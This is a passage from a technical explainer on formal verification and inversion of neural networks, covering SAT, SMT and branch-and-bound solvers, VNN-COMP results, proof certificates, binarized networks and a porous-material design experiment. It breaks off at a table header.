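6. If the linear program has a solution, the SAT solver fixes another unit. Once every unit is fixed, no triangles are left, so any solution is a genuine admissible input. If the clauses come to exclude every pattern, no admissible input exists.

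Suppose Planet skipped the tightening in the running example and kept the bounds at −1 and 1. If it turns h1 off, h2 has to supply the whole 0.6, so h2 must be on. The linear program then has no solution because the inputs add up to at most 1.4. Planet rules out h1 being off and turns it on. The relaxation still has solutions, so Planet must try h2 both on and off, and neither case has a solution.

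Conflict clauses save much more search in larger networks. In a network with 300 ReLUs, a clause about two of them eliminates a quarter of all patterns. To find short clauses, Planet lets the linear program violate the fixed states, subject to a penalty. It makes the most-violated state strict, solves again, and repeats until the strict states cannot all hold together.

In the same year, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which instead modifies the simplex algorithm. Reluplex treats a and h as separate variables and temporarily allows them to violate h = max(0, a). It then repairs one violating pair at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only if repeated repairs fail. According to Ehlers, Reluplex scaled orders of magnitude better than two general SMT solvers, which are SAT solvers extended with arithmetic. But it didn't support max-pooling directly, so users would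 have had to rewrite each pooling unit as many ReLUs.

Ehlers compared Planet with Yices, an SMT solver, and Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, but not with Reluplex. The test used 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. On their own, Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical. Adding Planet's relaxation to their constraints made both much faster, and Gurobi then usually beat Planet. For these queries, the relaxation seems to have mattered more than the specialized search.

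### Searching for the strongest possible 2

Ehlers also used Planet on a network that classifies images of digits, searching for an image whose score for 2 exceeded every other digit's score by a given margin. The network had 1,341 nodes and classified 95.05% of test digits correctly. It contained 18 ReLUs and 48 max-pooling units with 16 inputs each, which allows up to 16^48 × 2^18 patterns. The search ran on a single thread of a laptop processor.

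| Required margin | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Image found | 4 min 25 s |
| 30 | Image found | 32 min 35 s |
| 35 | No answer | Stopped after 4 hours |
| 50 | Proved impossible | 4 min 41 s |

The largest achievable margin is therefore at least 30 and less than 50. The hardest query was for a margin of 35, where solutions are rare or absent but the relaxation is too loose to exclude them. Gurobi with the relaxation also failed to settle this query within four hours.

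Both images are noisy, and Ehlers mentions sharp edges in the noise of the one with a margin of 30. A complete search doesn't make the answers look more natural, because C still includes images that look like static.

Ehlers did add a smoothness constraint in a separate robustness test, which checked whether noise could make the network label a real image of a 3 as a 4. Pixels near the border could not change. When each of the remaining pixels could change by up to 8% of the full range, Planet proved in 1 minute 47 seconds that no such noise exists. At 12%, it timed out after four hours.

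Ehlers then removed the limit on each pixel's change and required the noise in neighboring pixels to differ by at most 5%. The noise had to be zero near the border but could reach about half of the full range in the middle of the image. Planet proved in about nine minutes that no noise of this kind turns the 3 into a 4. So a constraint that makes C more realistic can also make the query easier to solve. Ehlers didn't apply the constraint to the search for a 2, so the experiment doesn't show whether smoothness would have produced a recognizable digit.

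### Why the worst case is hard

Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a four-layer ReLU network produces a given output. Their proof turns 3SAT, a classic hard problem, into network inversion. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies them all.

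The network has one input per variable, where +1 stands for true and −1 for false. It also has one unit per clause. For "p or q or not r", that unit is

u = ReLU(−p − q + r − 2)

The clause fails only if p and q are false and r is true. In that case, u = ReLU(1 + 1 + 1 − 2) = 1. Otherwise, the sum inside the ReLU is at most −1, so u = 0. The network outputs the sum of these units, which is the number of failed clauses, and the target for this output is 0.

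If the inputs can be any real numbers, setting them all to zero would reach this target without solving anything. Lei and colleagues prevent this with a second output. The network first clips each input z to between −1 and 1, which two layers of ReLUs can do:

v = 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(z + 1))

The clause units take these clipped values as input. The second output is the sum of the absolute values |v|, each computed as ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), as in the running example. With k variables, the sum reaches k only if every v is +1 or −1. So some input produces the output (0, k) if and only if the 3SAT problem has a solution.

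A method that solved every invertibility query in polynomial time would therefore also solve every 3SAT problem in polynomial time, along with thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have no such algorithm. But NP-hardness describes the worst case as networks grow, and many individual queries are much easier. If a network has two inputs and one layer of 300 ReLUs, each unit switches on or off along a line in the input square, and 300 lines cut a square into at most 45,151 regions. A computer can check every region, even though 300 units have 2^300 conceivable on/off patterns.

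Lei and colleagues also identified cases that are easy at any size. Inverting a single ReLU layer is a linear program, because each positive output gives an equation and each zero output gives an inequality. Deeper networks are also easy to invert, with high probability, if their weights are random and each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. About half of each layer's outputs are then positive, which gives enough equations to determine the layer's input uniquely.

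In an experiment on random networks with 250 hidden units and 600 outputs, the layer-by-layer method recovered the input in every run for networks with up to about 109 inputs. Gradient descent failed in every run for networks with 60 or more inputs. This result is most relevant to image generators, which expand a short code into a picture. Classifiers usually narrow toward the output, so undoing a layer leaves many possible inputs to that layer instead of one.

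### How far complete solvers reach in 2026

The best public evidence on these solvers comes from VNN-COMP, the annual verification contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven competing tools and 16 benchmarks in the main track. Ladner and colleagues report 13 tools, 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries for 2026. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 queries (94%), finding an input for 1,182 and proving that none exists for 1,982.

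α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound. It computes bounds on the output over all of C and stops if they exclude the target. Otherwise it splits the problem, either by fixing a ReLU as on or off or by dividing C into smaller boxes, and repeats the calculation on each part. Planet solved a linear program at each step, whereas α,β-CROWN passes linear bounds from layer to layer, which a graphics processor can do for many parts at once.

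For a ReLU that could be on or off, any line h ≥ αa with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the tightest result. For smaller networks, it can also pass the mixed-integer encoding to Gurobi.

NeuralSAT uses Planet's approach of learning conflict clauses as it searches, and came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. Katz's group now develops Marabou, another branch-and-bound solver. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) improved Marabou by relaxing small groups of ReLUs jointly, because a separate triangle relaxation for each ReLU ignores how the units' values depend on each other. Joint relaxation takes a lot of computation, so they applied it only to selected units. On robustness queries about digit classifiers, the new version solved 49% more queries than basic Marabou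 and took 17% less time.

The winner's results on individual benchmarks depend heavily on C:

| Benchmark | Number of inputs | Admissible inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 5 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | A whole square | 32 of 32 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2 to 6 | The whole state space | 12 of 12 |
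| Networks that encode 3SAT problems | 2 to 100 | Every input from 0 to 1 | 100 of 100 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | Small changes to a photograph | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | Small changes to a photograph | 160 of 200 |

Solvers have improved a lot on the ACAS Xu queries. The queries took from seconds to days when the Reluplex team introduced them, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

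The winner solved every query about VGG16, even though that network has 138 million parameters. When C is a small region around one photograph, many ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout the region, and the solver doesn't need to split them. The benchmarks where C is an entire domain mostly have six inputs or fewer. The main exception is the 3SAT networks, which are synthetic and have a single hidden layer. Unlike the photograph benchmarks, Ehlers's search for a 2 did not confine C to the neighborhood of a given picture, so the 94% is weak evidence of how solvers would do on queries of that kind.

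It is also not a success rate for typical robustness queries, because benchmark proposers often remove the easy ones. One benchmark uses six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. α,β-CROWN exceeded a 1,000-second time limit on 5% of the full set of 60,000 queries about these networks. It solved 38 of the 60 queries chosen for the contest, which deliberately included such timeouts.

Complete solvers matter most for proving that no input exists. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competition entry, runs a gradient search and then computes bounds without splitting the problem into cases. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, it found an input for all 662 queries where the winner found one, but it proved that no input exists for only 161 of the 418 queries where the winner did. On the 3SAT networks, two other tools found inputs for all 50 solvable problems but did not prove any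 of the 50 unsolvable ones unsolvable.

But gradient search can miss inputs that exist. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, a test for false proofs, and hid solutions in it that gradient methods have trouble finding. SuperSimple found none of these, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Checking a "no"

Anyone can check a claimed input by running the network on it, but a claim that no input exists depends on the solver being free of bugs. The competition organizers usually don't know the right answer, so they can detect a false claim of this kind only if another tool finds an input. In 2026 they counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, a new tool with a bug that corrupted the inputs it found.

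One tool's results can't always be checked against another's. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries in a benchmark on vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The benchmark's proposers had already removed the images for which an attack succeeded, so the benchmark may not reveal false proofs. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

A proof certificate lets a separate, simpler program check the solver's answer. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, describe Marabou's certificates as trees. Each branching point splits the problem into cases, and each leaf must contain a proof that its case is impossible.

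For the query y = 0.6 with x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5, the tree could have four leaves, one for each activation pattern. In the leaf where h1 is on and h2 is off, the constraints include x1 ≤ 1 and x1 − x2 = 0.6. Doubling the inequality and subtracting the equation gives x1 + x2 ≤ 1.4, which contradicts the query. The certificate only needs to list the multipliers, 2 and −1, and the checker can redo the arithmetic. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

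The number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of units, so certificates can use a lot of memory. Producing them also slows the solver, because it must turn off any shortcuts that the proof format doesn't cover. Elboher and colleagues propose merging units with similar values to get a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. One part of the certificate would then prove that the smaller network can't reach the target, and another would prove that the merging was valid. They expect this to make proofs much shorter, but left implementation and testing for later. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates for "no" answers as a long-term goal of the competition.

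### Exact arithmetic and rounded arithmetic

Even a correct certificate may not hold for the deployed network, because the constraints assume exact arithmetic and the deployed network rounds its results. The network's output may therefore narrowly miss a target that the exact calculation hits.

Rounding can also break properties that hold in exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function equal to x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, it never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. They cite earlier work showing that such discrepancies can invalidate many of the proofs that network verifiers produce.

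Solvers also use rounded arithmetic in their own calculations. Planet used a safety margin of 0.0001 when comparing values, and Ehlers found no disagreement between its results and those of Yices, which calculates exactly. PyRAT, which came third in 2025 and 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

A more thorough approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 short C programs, which ranged from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong answer for 3%. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are almost all +1 or −1, largely avoid the rounding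 problem because a logical formula can represent them exactly.

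## Invertibility as a named property: the 2018 definitions and the porous-material experiment

Some of the researchers who first wrote BNNs as logical formulas also introduced invertibility as a property to verify. In a 2018 list of properties worth proving about networks, Narodytska defined a feedforward network F as locally invertible for an output s if some x in C(X), the set of admissible inputs, satisfies F(x) = s. "Local" refers to the single output s, whereas in local robustness, which is also on the list, it refers to a single input. The list doesn't include a global version of invertibility, which would require every output in some set to have an admissible input that produces it.

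Narodytska added that without declarative constraints "a lot of noisy images will be generated", and that the constraints must come from the practical application. People who inverted digit classifiers had been getting such images since the 1990s.

Narodytska also mentioned the related problem of enumerating several inputs for the same output, "preferably diverse by some measure", but didn't propose a measure.

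### A formula that holds for almost every network

In the same year, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) surveyed the field in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* and sorted its work by three properties: invariance, equivalence and invertibility. They used "invariance" for rules of the form "whenever P, then Q", including robustness. Two networks are equivalent if they give the same output for the same input. Only two of the 17 works in their table dealt with invertibility: Ehlers's search for an image of a 2 and an experiment on porous materials.

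Their formula for invertibility, with F for the network, is

∀y ∃x: (post(y) and y = F(x)) ⟹ pre(x)

Here pre(x) means that x is in C, and post(y) means that y is in S. In words, for every y there is an x such that, if y is in the target set and F(x) = y, then x is admissible.

This can't be what they meant, because the formula is true for every non-constant network, whatever C and S are. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so for any y it is enough to pick an x that the network maps to a different output, and every non-constant network has such an x. In the running example, y = |x1 − x2| with the unit square as C and 1.2 as the target, x = (0, 0) gives 0. The "if" part is then false and the formula holds, even though no point in the square gives 1.2. The formula can fail only for a constant network, and then only if its one output is in S and C is empty.

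Two sensible statements lie close to the printed one:

| Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every target output is reachable from C | ∀y: post(y) ⟹ ∃x (pre(x) and y = F(x)) |
| Every input that reaches the target lies in C | ∀x ∀y: (post(y) and y = F(x)) ⟹ pre(x) |

Either condition can hold without the other. If S is the range from 0 to 1 and C is the unit square, every target in S is reachable from C, but the input (1.5, 1), which lies outside C, also reaches S. If S contains only −1, no input reaches it, so reachability fails, but it is trivially true that every input reaching S lies in C.

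They also require different computations. To check that only inputs in C reach the target, a solver searches for an x outside C with F(x) in S, which is one ordinary query. Checking whether a classifier is confident only near its training data takes this form. Narodytska's definition is the reachability of a single output. For a finite list of outputs, the solver can run one query per output. A continuous range is harder because the solver must show that an input exists for each of infinitely many outputs.

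Leofante and colleagues remark that a proof of invertibility might be less interesting than a "realization", a concrete input for a given output. Their condition for a realization joins three parts with "and": y is in S, y = F(x), and x is in C. This is the ordinary invertibility query, so the slip in the general formula did not harm the experiments. They also saw a use for negative answers, since showing that no input produces some output pattern may expose a fault that testing on examples would miss.

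### How a binarized unit becomes a counting rule

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to turn a BNN into a formula without approximating anything. A BNN consists of blocks that take in and give out lists of −1s and +1s. Each unit in a block performs three steps:

y = a·x + b

z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ

output = +1 if z ≥ 0, and −1 otherwise

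The weights a are all −1 or +1. The middle step, batch normalization, rescales y using averages collected during training, so b, α, μ, σ and γ can be any real numbers (with σ positive). These real numbers seem to rule out a purely logical description.

In their worked example, a unit has two inputs with weights 1 and −1, and b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. There are only four possible inputs:

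| x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.076 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −0.044 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0.196 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 0.076 | +1 |

Solving z ≥ 0 for the inputs gives x1 − x2 ≥ −1.27, to two decimals. But x1 − x2 is always a whole number, so rounding the threshold up to −1 changes nothing. Next, replace each x with a variable u that is 1 when x is +1 and 0 when x is −1. The rule becomes

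u1 + (1 − u2) ≥ 1

so the unit is on exactly when x1 is on or x2 is off. All five real parameters have disappeared.

The same steps work for a unit with n inputs. Each input contributes one condition, "this input is on" if its weight is +1 and "this input is off" if its weight is −1. The unit is on exactly when at least D of the n conditions hold, where D is a whole number computed from the parameters. If α is negative, the inequality reverses and the unit is on when the count is low. Rounding errors in the deployed network could change a unit's output only if the real threshold were very close to a possible value of the sum. In the example, the threshold is −1.27 and the nearest possible values are −2 and 0, so rounding errors are too small to change the output.

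To make a SAT solver count, Narodytska and colleagues used variables r(i, j), which are true when at least j of the first i conditions hold:

r(i, j) ⇔ r(i − 1, j) or (condition i and r(i − 1, j − 1))

The encoding is compact for one unit, but the formulas for digit classifiers with four internal blocks averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

Integer programming avoids the extra counting variables. If k is the number of conditions that hold and v is 1 when the unit is on, two inequalities are enough:

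k ≥ D·v

k ≤ (D − 1) + (n − D + 1)·v

The inequalities become loose when the solver relaxes v to any value between 0 and 1. With 100 inputs, D = 50 and k = 49, the unit is off, but the inequalities allow v to be as high as 0.98. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) attribute the difficulty of BNN queries to loose relaxations of this kind. They added inequalities derived one layer at a time, which let them verify networks against larger input changes in a limited time.

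A third option is to keep the counting rule whole and build a solver that applies it directly. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a SAT solver that tracks, for each unit, how many conditions are already true and how many are undecided. If the unit must be on and these two numbers add up to D, every undecided condition must be true. This lets the solver work backward from a required output toward the inputs. It proved that all 125 robustness queries in a test set of unsolvable queries had no solution, taking at most 500 seconds for each, and a separate, formally verified program confirmed 124 of the proofs. A leading solver that used ordinary clauses managed 77. Checking the proofs also exposed a bug in the new solver, which Yang and colleagues fixed.

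*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) proves that deciding whether any input gives a BNN a chosen output is NP-complete, so the problem remains hard in the worst case under any encoding. The proof is shorter than the one for ReLU networks because the inputs are already −1 or +1 and a single unit can act as a logic gate. For instance, a unit that outputs the sign of x1 + x2 + x3 + 2 computes "or", because it outputs −1 only if all three inputs are −1.

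Goyal and Dutta also describe an easy case, in which the admissible inputs C are copies of one image with a rectangle of a single shade of gray over part of it. For a fixed rectangle, each first-layer unit switches at most once as the shade goes from dark to light, so N units create at most N + 1 cases, and a program can test them all. If each covered pixel can have its own shade, the problem is NP-complete again.

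### Designing a porous material

Korneev, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Image Generation Using Binarized Neural Networks with Decision Procedures*, applied this encoding to a design problem involving porous materials, which include battery electrodes and some composites. The shape of the solid parts affects how easily ions or fluids pass through such a material. The team represented a piece of material as a 16 × 16 image, with black pixels for solid grains and white pixels for empty space. The target was a range for the dispersion coefficient, which describes transport through the material in one direction. The coefficient lay between 0.4 and 1, and they rescaled it to whole numbers from 40 to 100.

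Calculating the coefficient for an image requires solving a partial differential equation for diffusion. This is slow, and there is no obvious way to work backward from a coefficient to an image. There are also 2^256 possible images, or about 10^77, which is too many to try one by one. Korneev and colleagues therefore trained a BNN as a surrogate for the equation solver. It had three blocks with 100 units per layer and one numerical output. They trained it on 10,000 images with two grains and 5,000 with three, each labeled with the coefficient from the solver.

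They then wrote C by hand:

1. Each pixel belongs to exactly one grain or to the void, and the number of grains is fixed in advance.
2. Pixels of different grains may not share a side, so grains can't touch.
3. Each grain is connected, and so is the void, which means that no grain has a hole in it.
4. Each grain is compact, because solid particles tend to clump together and not to form long snakes.
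5. The pixels on the border of the image are void, which the diffusion equation requires.

To enforce compactness, they drew circles around the center of the grain. A pixel on one circle may be solid only if every pixel on the circle s steps further in is solid. They describe the grains for s = 1 as convex, although the rule also allows non-convex shapes, such as a full disc with a few extra pixels on its rim. The text requires a void border on all sides, but the printed formula covers only the last row and column. A void last row and column still separates the grains when copies of the image repeat side by side, as the model of the material assumes.

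The complete query combines these constraints with the BNN's formula and the required output range. An integer programming or SMT solver can then search for an image that satisfies the query.

### Keeping grains in one piece

Connectedness is the hard constraint to encode. It requires that any two pixels of a grain be joined by a path inside the grain, and Korneev and colleagues found that an encoding of all such paths would be prohibitively large. They simplified the problem before running the solver by choosing, for each grain, a random seed cell that had to be solid. They also fixed a directed graph, a set of arrows that lead from the seed to every other cell of the grid without forming a loop. The cells with arrows into a given cell are its parents. Connectedness then takes one short rule for each cell other than the seed: the cell may belong to the grain only if at least one of its parents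 does.

This works because every cell in the grain except the seed has a parent that is also in the grain. A walk from any cell through these parents can't loop, so it must end at the seed. Every cell therefore has a path to the seed inside the grain. Two grains and the void require about 768 of these rules (256 cells for each of the three), which is very few for the solver.

The price is that some valid shapes become impossible. Suppose that a cell's parents are the neighbors one step nearer the seed, as in an example that Korneev and colleagues give. Now consider this hook-shaped grain:

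■ ■ ■

□ □ ■

□ ■ ■

If the seed is the top left cell, the middle cell of the bottom row breaks the rule because its parents, the center cell and the bottom left cell, are both void. It touches the grain cell at the bottom right, but that cell is farther from the seed, so it isn't a parent. If the seed is instead the middle cell of the right-hand column, every cell satisfies the rule and the solver can produce the hook. The rule also applies to the void, which excludes grains with a notch that faces away from the void's seed.

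Drawing new seeds and graphs for each run makes more shapes available. In the experiments, the seeds changed from problem to problem but the method of building the graph stayed the same. The loss of shapes probably mattered little here, because the compactness rule already discourages hooks. Any image the solver finds is still valid, but a proof that no image exists covers only that choice of seeds, graph and s, and another choice might succeed.

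### What the solvers found

Korneev and colleagues divided the coefficient into six ranges and set 100 random problems for each range and each number of grains. They gave CPLEX, a commercial integer programming solver, and Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft, 600 seconds per problem.

| Required coefficient | CPLEX, two grains | Z3, two grains | CPLEX, three grains | Z3, three grains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
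| 40 to 49 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 to 59 | 99 | 89 | 100 | 97 |
| 60 to 69 | 99 | 81 | 96 | 97 |
| 70 to 79 | 98 | 74 | 99 | 97 |
| 80 to 89 | 100 | 56 | 100 | 96 |
| 90 to 100 | 41 | 12 | 84 | 54 |

CPLEX solved 1,116 of the 1,200 problems, averaging 25 seconds for two grains and 12 seconds for three. Z3 solved 951, averaging 94 seconds for two grains and 64 for three. Korneev and colleagues suspected that Z3's very general method of tracking nested counting constraints slowed it down. SAT outperformed integer programming in the robustness tests by Narodytska and colleagues, which used other solvers, so CPLEX's lead over Z3 doesn't show that integer programming suits BNNs better. For the smallest perturbations of MNIST digits in those tests, the SAT solver settled 180 of 200 queries and the integer programming solver settled 130.

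The paper doesn't define "solved". In the robustness tests, the word included proofs that no solution exists, but Korneev and colleagues plotted an error for every problem that CPLEX solved, which suggests that each one yielded an image. If so, the other 59 problems in the hardest two-grain range may be a mix of timeouts and problems with no solution. Geometry is unlikely to be the obstacle, because a high coefficient requires little solid material and an image with single-pixel grains nearly always satisfies the written rules. More likely, the surrogate rarely gives such a high output for two-grain images, or finding such an image takes too long.

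For comparison, Korneev and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the two-grain images. In a GAN, a generator produces images and a second network learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the generator to make more realistic images. The trained generator's images contained anywhere from one to five grains. One can discard images with the wrong number, but they expected that stricter rules on shape or size would mean discarding most images. The comparison was uneven because the solver had the number of grains as a written rule, while the GAN had to infer it from examples. Still, 10,000 correct examples did not teach this generator to produce two grains every time. Researchers later trained generators to satisfy constraints.

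Network size was the main limitation. Korneev and colleagues estimated that industrial uses would need networks with hundreds of thousands of weights, while theirs had about 46,000 if every layer was fully connected. They called for solvers specialized in counting constraints, which Yang and colleagues have since built. Narodytska et al. instead redesigned the BNN and its training to suit existing solvers (*In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*), which let them answer such queries for larger networks without losing accuracy.

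### Why the error doubled

Every image that CPLEX found satisfied the geometric rules and gave a network output in the required range. Korneev and colleagues then ran the equation solver on each image to check whether the material itself would have the required coefficient. The surrogate's mean error on these images was about 10, compared with 4.2 for two grains and 5.1 for three on the original images.

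An error of 10 is large because each required range is only about ten units wide. If the network predicts a coefficient of 65 for an image but the true value is 55 or 75, the image falls outside the required range of 60 to 69. Many of the generated images therefore probably lacked the required property.

Korneev and colleagues considered the result reasonable given the surrogate's original error. They attributed the remaining error purely to the BNN and suggested making it more accurate, for example with more layers or some non-binarized layers. This is correct in that a perfect surrogate would have no error on any image, and a non-binarized version of the network did reach an error of 2.5 on the two-grain images. But an average error of 4 or 5 doesn't explain why the error is 10 on the images the solver picked.

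Part of the increase may have causes other than the search. The paper doesn't say whether the errors of 4.2 and 5.1 were measured on training images or on new ones, and networks usually do worse on new images. The grains that the hand-written rules allow may also look different from those in the training set. And each range received 100 problems regardless of how common it was in the training data, so ranges with few examples could raise the average.

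The search itself could also add to the error, even if the solver picked its answer at random from everything that fits. In an invented example, 1% of admissible images truly have a coefficient in the required range. The network recognizes 80% of them, but also wrongly places 3% of all other images in the range. Out of 10,000 admissible images, it would put 80 there correctly and 297 by mistake, so only about one in five of the solver's possible answers would be right. The effect doesn't depend much on these exact numbers. When true solutions are rare, even a small error rate over a huge C can produce more false solutions than true ones, and the solver can't tell them apart.

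One could separate these explanations by running the equation solver on random images that meet the geometric rules but have no required coefficient. If the surrogate is off by about 10 on those as well, unfamiliar shapes cause the larger error; if it is off by about 5, the selection does. The direction of the errors would also help, since selection should produce images whose true coefficients lie closer to the common values than the network predicts. Korneev and colleagues did not run this test and reported only the size of the errors, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

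Later engineering studies make it plausible that searching contributes to the surrogate's error. *HFORD* (2026), on the design of tiny inductive components for radio chips, describes an "optimization illusion". The search finds a design that meets the target almost perfectly according to the surrogate, but a full electromagnetic simulation shows a large error, even though the surrogate was accurate on held-out data. The paper reports that this happens outside the region covered by the training data, especially near the limits of achievable performance. In *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026), the surrogate and the physics also diverged mainly near or beyond the edge of the training data, but only in a few cases, and the solutions stayed close to the best ones. Both studies are indirect evidence about the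 porous materials, because their optimizers push toward the best predicted value, which selects more strongly than asking for any image in a range.

If searching does contribute, a lower average error on the training images may not be enough, because the solver can still land on inputs where the surrogate is wrong. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) instead restricts the admissible designs, using a validity signal between 0 and 1 that falls as a design moves away from the training data. A design is accepted only if the signal stays high enough under all the conditions it reaches during its own maneuvers. The signal can come from the density of the training data or from the disagreement among several networks trained for the same task. For the porous materials, a similar constraint would limit C to grains on which the BNN is reliable. This condition is very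 hard to write by hand, unlike one on the number of grains.

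## Input constraints learned from data, from 2019

Hand-written rules worked for grains on a 16 × 16 grid, but nobody knows how to write them for photographs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, examined a network that Audi had developed to read a camera image and choose the next point for a car to steer toward. One of their queries is whether any image of a road that bends strongly to the right makes the network steer strongly to the left. S is easy to write because it is a range of steering outputs. C is the set of images of such roads, which they considered practically impossible to express as constraints on pixels. They report that if C is instead every image with pixel values between 0 and 1, verification always produces counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without texture.

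A formula that captured every position, shape and orientation of a stop sign would itself be a stop-sign detector. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that if people could write such a formula, they wouldn't need machine learning for the task. Researchers have therefore turned to learning C from examples, using a second neural network in place of a handwritten formula.

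### A generator in front of the network

Most of this work uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z, the latent code, into something that resembles the training data. The query becomes:

Is there a z in Z with F(G(z)) in S?

Z is usually a box, such as all codes whose entries lie between −3 and 3. The admissible inputs are the outputs of G for codes in this box. G followed by F forms one longer feedforward network, so an existing solver can search it if it supports both networks' layers. Running G on the code the solver finds gives the input.

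Suppose that in the training data for the running example, x1 and x2 always add up to 1. A generator could learn G(z) = (z, 1 − z), with z from 0 to 1. Then F(G(z)) = |2z − 1|, and y = 0.6 has two solutions, z = 0.8 and z = 0.2, which give the inputs (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Using the generator reduces the original preimage from two line segments to these two points, without anyone having to specify that the inputs add up to 1.

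The solver now has fewer inputs to search but more ReLUs. A 784-pixel image of a shoe may have a latent code with only two entries, and a solver can easily split a two-dimensional box into small pieces. But every ReLU in G that could be on or off adds to the number of activation patterns, and generators that produce sharp images tend to be large.

In 2019, Fijalkow and Gupta proposed using generative models to specify robustness. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, group that proposal with methods that estimate robustness statistically or search for failures using gradients, neither of which can prove that no failures exist.

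Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, connected generators to existing verifiers. Their main generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses an image into a latent code and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training also pushes the codes toward a standard normal distribution, so a box around zero is a reasonable choice for Z. The box from −3 to 3 in each dimension contains 99.5% of randomly drawn codes in the two dimensions of their first experiment, but would contain only about 25% in the 512 dimensions of their largest models, because a code falls outside the box if any one of its coordinates does.

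The first experiment tested 20 properties of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. One property is that the network ranks "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it labels an image a sneaker. Toledo and colleagues ran four gradient-based attacks and three verifiers, with and without the decoder. Without the decoder, the attacks found violations that looked like random noise, and the verifiers found ones made of blocks of similar pixels with little pattern. Most of the violations found with the decoder looked somewhat like boots, pants or sandals.

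To measure this, they scored how faithfully a larger VAE could reconstruct each violation, with 1 meaning a perfect copy. The median score rose from under 0.1 to above 0.6. The measure favors their method because the generator is also a VAE and was trained on the same dataset. The violations tended to score higher than real test images, so a high score is weak evidence that an image is realistic.

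The generator also made some proofs possible. In 25 of its 100 runs (20 properties, five runs each), the verifier nnenum proved that no violation exists, while no verifier proved this for the original network. But the decoder had to be tiny for the verifiers to handle it. It has two latent dimensions and one hidden layer of 24 units, so it can produce only a two-dimensional family of pictures, a very small part of what clothing can look like.

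For a drone controller with more than 475,000 neurons, Toledo and colleagues dropped the verifiers because they did not scale, and used only a gradient attack. The attack found violations of all ten properties without a generator, of six with a VAE and of two with a GAN. Where it found no violation, the property may hold for real camera images, the attack may have missed a violation, or the generator may be unable to produce the images that violate the property.

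### Taking the decoder out of the solver's problem

Hanspal and Lomuscio kept the latent code but spared the solver the decoder. They split a classifier in two after one of its later layers. The first part turns an image into a list of features, and the second part turns the features into a label. They then trained an extra stage, the encoding head, which maps the features to a latent code of the same length, and a decoder that turns codes into images. Since the encoding head is invertible, the solver can start from a set of codes, undo the head to recover the features, and run only the last part of the classifier:

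latent code → features → label

The decoder is used only for training and for drawing the counterexamples. The solver skips it, along with the classifier's first layers, which contain most of the ReLUs.

A typical query takes two images that differ in one respect, such as the pose of an object, and asks whether any code on the straight line between their codes changes the label. One test used 100 such queries about a network that classifies 64 × 64 pictures of celebrities' faces by gender. It compared the proposed design with the usual one, which places a decoder before the whole network.

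| Design | Activations to analyze | Proved that no code changes the label | Found a code that does | Undecided | Average time per proof |
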